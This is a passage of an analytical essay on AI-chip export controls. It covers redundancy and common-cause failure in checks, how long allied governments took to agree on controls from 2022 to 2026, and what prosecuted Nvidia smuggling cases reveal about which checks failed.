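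The beta-factor model assumes, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, that a common cause disables every part in the group. But a forged certificate might fool three officials and leave the fourth with an ordinary chance of noticing, in which case 15% gets through instead of 25%. Other models in the NRC's handbook, such as the alpha-factor model, can handle partial failures like this, but they need more data, and the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, calls one standard full analysis very labour-intensive. Engineers can draw on operating records for data, whereas records of smuggling mostly cover failed attempts.

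Chip controls also face deliberate attack, which reactors mostly don't. A forger looks for the one document that everybody trusts, whereas volcanic ash hits aircraft by accident. Any β that an analyst estimates from past cases is therefore likely to be too low for the next one.

### Guards who know about each other

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra check can be harmful, not just nearly useless. After the attacks of September 2001, experts pressed Congress for more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that more guards might make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons.

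One is again common-cause failure (he calls it common-mode error), because an extra part can bring a new way for everything to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his illustration, in which 40% of engine failures on an aircraft destroy all the other engines too, for instance by fire. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is unrealistically high but makes the pattern easy to see, an aircraft that can fly on one engine crashes 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. Boeing put two engines on the 777 after a similar analysis.

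In a guard force, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who works for the other side. In export checks, it is a corrupt official who can do more than neglect his own job, for example by issuing a clearance that everyone after him accepts. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each official has a 5% chance of being corrupt and that one corrupt official is enough to get the crate past all the others.

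| Number of checks, each catching half | Leak if independent | Leak if one forgery fools everyone 20% of the time | Leak if one corrupt official in the chain is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 53% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 25% | 24% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 21% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 40% |

With corruptible officials, four checks are the best the agency can do, and ten are worse than two. The 5% is invented, but the worry about guards is not. One database blames guards for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. (Without knowing what share of the staff were guards, it is hard to tell whether 41% is a lot.)

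Sagan's next reason is shirking. Guards, unlike spare engines, know about each other, and each may relax because someone else is on duty. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, similarly criticises earlier work on duplicate agencies for taking each agency's behaviour as given and so leaving out any strategic response. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together then stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, five stop 56% and six stop none.

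*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply in the same journal, shows how much this depends on the way each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness. If each one instead reduces his colleagues' remaining effectiveness by 15%, the total climbs to about 92% at five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, five guards reach 99%. Bunn thinks the gentler curves are more plausible, because the people who run guarded sites employ large numbers of guards and presumably have some reason to. He adds that a bigger force can put two people on every sensitive job, and that one traitor among twenty does less harm than one among five. But he also lists drawbacks that Sagan left out, such as hurried hiring with weaker background checks. An agency that went from 25 officers abroad to 65, as BIS wants to, might have that problem.

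When Bunn wrote, no public data could settle the question, and he proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged. An export agency could do the same by sending fake orders through its own checks. Until somebody does, a break-even point is more useful than a forecast. In the earlier example, four independent checks that each catch half of illicit orders let through 6.25%. Suppose a customer-certification scheme that also catches half is added in front of them. If the four officials stay as careful as before, the share that gets through falls to 3.1%. If they relax because the customer already has a certificate, and each now catches only 30%, it rises to 12%. The scheme does harm once each official's catch rate drops below about 40%.

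Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risk because the safeguards look good. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joint had two rubber O-rings so that the second would seal if the first leaked. Managers at the booster's manufacturer had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the spare. The cold had affected both rings. Acquisition Talk uses the same O-ring as an example of a part with no backup, which shows how easily a common cause can make two parts fail together. In export control, the equivalent would be a ministry that adds a check, halves the share of chips diverted, and then licenses twice as many to risky destinations, so that just as many are diverted as before.

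Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force that keeps hiring until security looks adequate. Of the three problems, only common-mode error, in the form of infiltrators among the new guards, reduced security on its own. Shirking wasted money and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation left the site with less margin but did not cause a decline. The backfire disappeared when managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards along with the number of guards. These results come from assumed numbers, so they show what follows from Sagan's ideas but can't confirm them. Ghaffarzadegan never let a guard's effectiveness drop below 55%, so a big enough force would always outweigh the shirking.

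In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) said that redundancy, as Sagan discusses it, has little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan reports one reason for doubt, which is that an extra guard counts as a backup only if he can do the whole job. This objection applies well to compute. Customs officers in three countries can back each other up when checking a crate, but no number of customs checks will catch remote access.

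### More attempts, and other routes

The 6.25% is the chance that a single attempt gets through, and smugglers can make several. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9375³, or 17.6%. With eleven, it is about 51%.

How much this matters depends on what the buyer wants. The expected share of goods that arrives is still 6.25%, so a buyer who wants thousands of accelerators has to pay for sixteen to receive one. If he can resell them at twice the purchase price, he needs at least half of them to arrive to cover the cost of the hardware, so a control that lets through 6.25% would ruin him. But a buyer who wants one machine to take apart and copy will keep trying until one arrives.

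Attempts are also rarely independent. In the forged-certificate example, a first shipment gets through 25% of the time. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the certificate is one that fools everybody, because such certificates account for 20 of those 25 percentage points. A second shipment with the same papers then gets through 81% of the time. So a careful smuggler sends something cheap first, and an agency that ignores small violations lets him find out which papers work. But the agency can also learn from a failed shipment which company to watch.

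Smugglers can also change the route. The multiplication so far assumes that the checks are in sequence on a single path. Suppose instead that there are two paths, one with checks that catch 90% of forbidden shipments and the other with checks that catch 20%. If smugglers split their shipments evenly, 45% get through. Once they all learn which path is easier and switch to it, 80% get through.

Once smugglers all use the weak route, more effort on the strong one doesn't reduce the leak. Raising the strong route's catch rate from 90% to 99% leaves the leak at 80%, while raising the weak route's from 20% to 40% cuts it to 60%. If the agency could move inspectors so that both routes caught 55%, the leak would be 45% whichever route smugglers chose. The average catch rate would be 55% before and after the move, but the control would stop more than half the smuggling instead of a fifth. The same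 problem arises among companies. If there are a hundred resellers and each is 98% likely to refuse a dirty order, the chance that at least one accepts is 87%.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983, corrected 1985), the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed how people behave when the lowest contribution to a shared good determines what everybody gets. For example, when many farmers each own a section of a sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest section. The total is *X* = min *xᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is member *i*'s contribution. Economists usually assume instead that contributions add up, which tempts everyone to leave the work to others. That temptation is weaker under the weakest-link rule, because nobody can make up for a neighbour's shortfall, and strongest under the "best-shot" rule, where only the largest contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three rules in *An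 Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* on people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions.

The weakest-link theory assumes that every country wants the control to work. A country that earns money from transit trade and doesn't much care who ends up with the chips has no reason to improve its enforcement. Even a country that does care gains nothing by enforcing more strictly than the laxest country, so all of them may settle at a low level. Cornes (2007) treats the pure weakest-link rule as one end of a range that includes "weaker-link" goods, for which small contributions matter most but larger ones still count. If smugglers split evenly between two routes, a point of catch rate is worth the same on either, so the contributions simply add up. As smugglers move to the easier route, its catch rate matters more, which makes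 this a weaker-link case. Once they have all moved, only that route's catch rate matters, as in the pure weakest-link rule. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational Public Goods*, find that with suitable institutions countries can do better on weaker-link goods than they would by acting separately. For chips, the obvious arrangement is for the countries that care most to pay for inspectors in the countries that care least.

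### What honest buyers pay

Each check that makes smuggling harder also blocks some lawful sales, because honest buyers need every approval too. If ten independent checks each wrongly refuse 2% of lawful sales, 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, pass all ten, so the control blocks about 18% of lawful sales.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempted sales are forbidden, and each check independently catches half of the forbidden sales that reach it and wrongly refuses 2% of the lawful ones. Four checks let about three forbidden sales through and turn away 74 lawful buyers. A fifth stops between one and two more forbidden sales and turns away about 17 more lawful buyers, or roughly eleven for every forbidden sale it stops. The tenth turns away 16 more, nearly as many as the fifth, but so few forbidden sales are left by then that it refuses about 320 lawful sales for each forbidden one it stops.

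How many sign-offs to require depends on how much worse a forbidden sale is than a lost lawful one, which arithmetic alone can't determine. Losing eleven honest customers may already be too much to keep a single server from a forbidden buyer, but losing 320 might be well worth it to keep a hostile army from getting the last parts of a cluster it needs.

Suppose every check lets buyers ask again, as Elinor Bowen suggested for approvals. If the two tries are independent, ten checks wrongly block 0.4% of lawful sales instead of 18%. But smugglers also get a second try, so each check now stops only a quarter of their shipments. Ten checks let through 5.6% of forbidden sales instead of 0.1%, and four let through 32% instead of 6.25%. An appeal is safe only if the second look distinguishes smugglers from honest buyers better than the first did, for example because the buyer has to produce new evidence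 or show someone round the building.

### What happens if nobody signs

To sort any sign-off, ask what would happen if the party responsible did nothing at all.

| If the party does nothing | Example | What one more of these does | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control never starts | The Dutch government's restriction on ASML's machines | Lowers the chance of having a control | Drop it, bundle it with others, or accept a quorum |
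| A lawful sale stalls | A BIS licence for the Malaysian data centre's servers | Delays honest buyers and wrongly refuses some | Keep these few and fast, with an appeal that demands new evidence |
| A forbidden sale passes | A customs officer's decision to open a crate | Shrinks the leak, if it does not rely on the same papers and sits on the route smugglers use | Add it where the control is weakest |

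The question applies to each act rather than each party, so a BIS licence belongs in the second row and a BIS inspection in the third. Signatures from different governments can also belong in different rows. The Dutch signature on ASML's machines belongs in the first, while a matching rule from a small country that only assembles servers belongs in the third.

Lawmakers can move a sign-off between rows by changing what happens when an official doesn't respond. Suppose a licensing agency had 60 days to object, after which the sale could go ahead. A slow official could no longer delay honest buyers past that deadline, but every forbidden application that the agency failed to read in time would go through.

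## How often have governments agreed on chip controls, and how long did it take?

Since 2022, several governments have had to decide on chip controls. The dates of those decisions give a rough estimate of *p* and of how long approval takes.

### Washington, then Tokyo and The Hague

On 7 October 2022 BIS published two sets of restrictions on China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the first as a ban on any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100. The second covered the machines that make advanced chips. No foreign government had to approve either, and both were in force within two weeks.

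Two gaps soon appeared. The chip limit depended partly on how fast one chip could exchange data with another, so Nvidia slowed those connections and legally sold the slower models, the A800 and H800, in China until BIS rewrote the limit in October 2023. The limits on machines fell hardest on American firms, while ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still supply many of the same Chinese factories. The United States therefore needed the consent of the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies stood to gain if they refused.

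The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 and never published its text. Japan announced controls on 23 kinds of equipment at the end of March and brought them into force on 23 July. The Dutch trade minister told parliament about the planned controls in March, and the government published its regulation on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 September. Japan's controls took effect nine and a half months after the American rules, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after them.

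Agreement in principle took less than four of those months. Drafting, consultation and notice to companies took the rest, nearly two-thirds of the total, so a planner who counts only consents will underestimate the delay. The count also starts late, since the US had been pressing the Dutch about ASML since at least 2018, and the Dutch government had withheld a licence for ASML's most advanced machines since 2019.

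Both partners agreed to weaker controls than Washington had imposed on its own firms. Neither copied the American rule that stops US citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. The Dutch list began with the NXT:2000i machine and left out the slightly older 1980i, which can also make fairly advanced chips if each wafer passes through it more times. ASML could keep servicing machines it had already sold, and its licences let it deliver some listed machines until the end of 2023.

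Chinese buyers used the time, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was catching up on old orders, which is probably partly true, but buyers with old orders also had a reason to want them filled before September.

BIS acted alone on the older machines in October 2023, claiming jurisdiction over any that contained American parts and were bound for an advanced Chinese factory. The Dutch government took over that licensing in September 2024, 23 months after the first American rules. The controls on machines were late and partial, but they seem to have worked. McGuire credits them with keeping SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for the A100.

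### One signature was not enough

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, without waiting for US allies to agree. The rule set up a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. Eighteen close partners could buy them almost freely, countries under an arms embargo could buy almost none, and all other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, faced limits. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

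Formally, this took one approval, from BIS. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American partners and allies were protesting at the time. BIS promised a replacement but did not settle what it would contain. For the next year and a half, exporters could not be sure whether the parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied. BIS removed most of the text on 19 November 2026, 22 months after issuing it.

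The change of president four months earlier explains the rule's failure at least as well as the lack of allied consent does, and there is no way to test what the protests would have achieved without the election. Either way, counting formal approvals would have given the wrong forecast. The governments in the middle group had no vote on the rule, but they could still complain to an administration that had not written it and had no stake in defending it.

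Governments must also keep approving a control every year. Suppose each participating government independently has a 20% chance of abandoning a control in a given year, and one departure is enough to end it. A control run by one government then has an 80% chance of lasting the year, and one that depends on three governments has a 51% chance. A control that took eleven months to negotiate could easily be in force for less time than that.

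The replacement came much faster. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, and it had legal force three days later. Its main provisions concern remote access, but it also requires licences for sales to five more countries, none of which had to agree. The Straits Times noted that the filing came as President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, and that he often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. It also reported that the Commerce Department was under pressure to look tough after accusations that it had ignored smuggling. A government that can make a rule in three days, for reasons like these, can also quickly trade it away.

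### Two governments had to allow the sale

Nvidia's sales of less restricted chips to China require two governments to agree to allow trade, rather than to restrict it. Washington decides whether Nvidia may export a chip, and Beijing decides whether Chinese companies may import it.

The first of these chips was the H20, a weakened version of Nvidia's H200 that fitted under the American limits. Washington barred its sale to China in April 2025 (Tam and Tam, 2025, *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*) and lifted the ban three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August the administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. At the end of that month, Fortune (2025) reported that the government had published no regulation setting out this arrangement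 and that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter.

Beijing then kept the H20 out of China. By October Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was saying the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025).

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said China could have the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS turned the announcement into a rule in 38 days. Until then it had presumed it would refuse such sales. Under the rule it would judge each application on its merits, provided that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below a set limit.

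The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds several sign-offs to the conditions on supply and customer screening already described. An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test a sample of the chips in the United States before they are exported. The exporter must list any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, Russia or six other countries. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must pass through the United States on its way to China to qualify. The bureau expected the revision to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

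American officials seem to have wanted these approvals. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed them up (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). By July 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. But Kessler told Congress that month that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

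Beijing's approval was missing, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) reported that the Chinese government restricted purchases of the H200 to help its own chipmakers. Nvidia reportedly halted production for China in early March, but less than two weeks later Huang was restarting it because customers had sent orders, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026).

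In August Beijing began granting import licences case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

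At the end of August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China. The company nevertheless sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips there in the quarter to October. On 17 November it told analysts that it was no longer shipping them to China and expected no further sales, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This was still the case at the start of December 2026, although the American policy of case-by-case approval remained in place.

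The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. If an H200 costs around $30,000, which is a guess, China bought about 80,000 chips. McGuire warned in December 2025 that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were probably a few per cent of three million.

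Beijing may well have refused the H20 both to get a better offer from Washington and to protect Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. McGuire thought the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and Washington did then offer a better chip, the H200. But Beijing took eight months to let in a limited number of H200s, which is easier to explain by protectionism than by bargaining alone. If both motives were at work, the refusal was conditional, like the vetoes in Oakland, but no American concession on chips could have fully met its conditions.

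In about 17 of the 20 months from April 2025 to the start of December 2026, Washington was willing, at least in principle, to allow sales of at least one restricted chip to China. Both governments were willing to allow such sales in about three of those months. For several months in 2026, a Chinese decision therefore limited Nvidia's legal sales to China more than an American one did, and any estimate of how well the American control works should allow for that. Beijing could reverse its decision at any time.

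China is also building its own controls. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft for public comment that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The design of AI chips with parts stacked in layers or mounted side by side would be among the restricted technologies, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. As with the American rules, no other government has to agree.

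### Clubs where everybody has a veto

Older export controls show what happens when more than two or three governments have to agree. During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in 1950. It was not based on a treaty. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China, and made decisions unanimously.

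Requiring unanimity made it harder to put a machine on the control list and harder to sell one already on it. Every member had to agree to a listing, so one objector could prevent it. A member that wanted to sell a listed machine had to ask the others for an exception, which any one of them could block. In practice, members granted most of the exceptions requested, so the second veto restricted sales less than it could have.

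CoCom's best-known failure came from companies evading a ban that every member had approved, not from a veto. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The companies described the goods on their export papers as simpler models that the ban did not cover, and both governments allowed the exports.

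In December 1985, about three years after deliveries began, a former employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal wrote to CoCom. Japan's trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine, which denied everything, and the ministry accepted the denial. Japan began to prosecute only in 1987, under heavy American pressure. Congress later barred federal agencies from buying from Toshiba and Kongsberg's parent companies for three years. (How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still in dispute, since some quieter submarines were at sea before they arrived.)

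The affair is a common-cause failure of the forged-certificate kind, because Japan and Norway both relied on what the exporters wrote.

CoCom closed in March 1994. Thirty-three governments founded its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, more than two years later, in July 1996, and it now has 42 members. They still agree on the lists of controlled items by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. A member that refuses to sell a listed item tells the others, and if one of them then sells it anyway, it is supposed to tell the rest afterwards. Any member can therefore still block a new control, which makes controls hard to adopt, but members can no longer veto each other's sales as they could under CoCom, which makes controls easier to evade.

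The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members include Russia but not China. If each government independently agreed to a proposal 95% of the time, all 42 would agree about 12% of the time, while a group of three would all agree 86% of the time. But these figures hardly matter when one member is a target of the controls. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have struggled to add new items. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and several others responded in 2024 by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, which kept their lists aligned without Russia's agreement. That September, the United States waived its licence requirement for countries that matched its list.

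### A handful of cases

| Decision | Whose approval it needed | Approvals obtained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip and equipment rules, October 2022 | United States | 1 of 1 | In force within two weeks |
| Matching equipment controls | Japan, Netherlands | 2 of 2 | 9½ and 11 months after the US rules |
| Dutch licensing of older ASML machines | Netherlands | 1 of 1 | 23 months after the US rules |
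| AI Diffusion Rule | United States | 1, then withdrawn | Dropped after 4 months, removed after 22 |
| H20 sales to China, from July 2025 | United States, China | 1 of 2 | Beijing's approval never came |
| H200 sales to China | United States, China | 2 of 2, for limited numbers | 8 months to the August deliveries; sales ended 3 months later |
| Founding of Wassenaar | 33 governments | 33 of 33 | 27 months after CoCom closed |

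Allied governments agreed every time in this table, but it would be a mistake to put *p* = 1 into the formula. A government that agreed to such requests only 22% of the time would still agree to two in a row about once in twenty. Japan and the Netherlands also answered the same American request in the same month, so they may count as little more than one observation. The second Dutch agreement may not be independent evidence either, because the Netherlands had already agreed once.

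The cases are also a biased sample. Washington asked Japan and the Netherlands because they were close allies and home to the companies that mattered. Diplomats tend to sound each other out before they formally propose anything, and ideas dropped at that stage leave no record. Suppose officials have 20 ideas for joint controls, ten with a 90% chance of agreement and ten with a 10% chance, and they raise only the first ten. The record will show about nine successes out of ten, when the average chance of agreement across all 20 is 50%.

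The table of published rules can also understate cooperation, because it leaves out quiet help, such as an official slowing down a licence as a favour to an ally. On balance, it probably overstates the odds of agreement, since failed proposals are easier to hide than new regulations.

The timing is less doubtful. A small group of friendly governments needed most of a year to get from the American rules to matching laws, and a large group took over two years to set up a body with weaker powers than its predecessor. A single government could act in days or weeks, and undo its work about as quickly. So few cases are only a rough guide, but none on record supports assuming that a new control with two or three allies will take less than nine months.

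### What a year of delay costs

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI separately estimates that total computing capacity grew at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold in one year. If governments negotiate for *T* years, the world's stock of AI compute therefore grows by a factor of about 2.5ᵀ, and about 1 − 2.5⁻ᵀ of the final stock arrives during the negotiations.

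| Length of delay | Growth of the stock | Share of the final stock sold during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (the November 2026 rule) | 1.01 times | 1% |
| 9½ months (Japan) | 2.1 times | 52% |
| 11 months (Netherlands) | 2.3 times | 57% |
| 23 months (older ASML machines) | 5.8 times | 83% |

The Dutch and Japanese measures covered machines, so the last column shows how delays of that length would affect a control on chips at today's growth rate. If a chip control took as long as the Dutch one, more than half of all the world's AI compute would already have been sold under the old rules. Belfield points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build. Five years of growth at the present rate would multiply the stock of AI compute almost a hundredfold, although growth has already slowed from its surge in 2023 and may well slow further.

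Stockpiling makes this worse. If a buyer's stock would normally grow 2.3-fold in eleven months, but the buyer doubles its purchases as soon as the talks leak, it would end the period with 3.6 times its original stock.

The harm this does depends on what the control is for. If the aim is to keep a rival's share of the world's compute small, growth in the world's stock soon makes up for the delay. A buyer who has 10% of the stock when the control starts, and gets nothing more, has 5% nine months later and less than 2% after two years. With an eleven-month delay, the rival's share falls to any given level about eleven months later, and the stockpiling in the example adds about six more months.

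Growth in the world's compute doesn't help if the aim is to stop somebody from getting enough chips for a dangerous project. A buyer who gets the 100,000 chips it needs in the tenth month of the talks can use them for as long as they work, even if they later become a small share of the world's total.

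## Which checks failed in the prosecuted smuggling cases?

Court papers are the most detailed public record of how governments catch people who break compute controls. By 1 December 2026, five American prosecutions over Nvidia equipment bound for China had 14 defendants in total, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The cases had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Taiwanese prosecutors have also brought a case. Much of the record is still allegation, because indictments and criminal complaints only set out what prosecutors hope to prove.

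The record is also biased because it includes only detected cases. Suppose half of all smugglers are careless and have a 50% chance of getting caught, while the other half are careful and have a 5% chance. About 91% of those caught will be careless, so court papers will make smugglers look clumsier than they are. The record omits most of the checks that worked, too, since a seller who turns down a suspicious order seldom appears in a press release. Prosecutors usually charge people they have some hope of arresting, so a route with nobody in the United States would rarely appear in American courts.

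### One warehouse, two inspections

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, sat on the board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it pointed out the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

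The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, on to Company-1, and then to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, or roughly $25 million a day.

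As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds lifted. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

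In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines were already in China. When the US Commerce Department did its own post-shipment check in December 2025, some of the same replicas were in place at a rented warehouse. EconoTimes reports a further allegation that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations the day before the visit.

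The company and the Commerce Department sent people with different employers and interests, but their checks were not independent, because both relied on looking at boxes in premises that the buyer controlled. Suppose replicas are good enough to fool every visitor in 60% of cases, and each visitor has an 80% chance of spotting them in the rest. One visit then misses the fraud 68% of the time, and two visits miss it 62% of the time. If the second check instead relied on something the replicas couldn't imitate, such as having the machines run a calculation, and caught 80% of frauds, the two together would miss only 14%. Electricity use is also hard to fake. At full load, 2,107 eight-chip servers would draw about 20 megawatts, so a buyer who claims to be using them should have a large power bill.

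Timing was also a weakness. BIS arranges these visits in advance, which gives a dishonest host time to prepare. The audit came about three months after the busiest weeks of diversion, and the Commerce visit about seven months after them. Even a perfect inspection in December could have blocked the next order but not recovered the servers already diverted.

In a plea agreement reached on 12 November 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, remains at large. Charles Liang, Supermicro's chief executive, said the three had also deceived the company. The company cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation. Sun's plea makes the account of the warehouse more believable, but a jury has yet to decide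 whether Liaw helped to get the holds lifted.

### Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one with new charges or defendants. It accuses Shuwei "Sam" Shao of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others to divert servers, "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, is not among the three defendants, who are all individuals.

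The government had suspected diversion long before that. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

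Nvidia stopped selling between five and eighteen months after the first official suspicion, and the first charges came about eighteen months after that. An open investigation doesn't stop a sale by itself. BIS can write to a seller and require a licence for a particular buyer, but the letter may warn the suspect, so investigators who want evidence have a reason to wait. Gathering evidence and stopping the next shipment can therefore interfere with each other.

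### Papers that looked fine

In the Tampa case, from November 2025, prosecutors allege that four people used a front company, Janford Realtor, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Two exports, totalling 400 A100 chips, got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

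FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that the local US attorney asked why a Tampa realty company was sending advanced chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Any seller could have asked the same question in 2024 after reading the name on the order. But the supplier in this case, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, is one of the four people charged.

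In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Shipping papers misstated what the goods were and who was receiving them. More than $50 million from China helped fund the scheme. The US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets, according to the Texas broadcaster KEDT (2025), so a check of its finances would have raised questions.

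Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through stand-in buyers who said the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. The chips then moved under a made-up brand name, with papers describing them as generic computer parts. Both have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports.

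A sale inside the United States is not an export, which helps explain why American front companies are useful to smugglers. In November 2026 a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with the gap involving American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Physical control of the goods worked in Houston. Agents detained shipments, and Yuan allegedly discussed what story would get some of them released. Investigators seized more than $50 million of chips. If all of those chips belonged to Hsu's scheme, they would be about a third of the $160 million.

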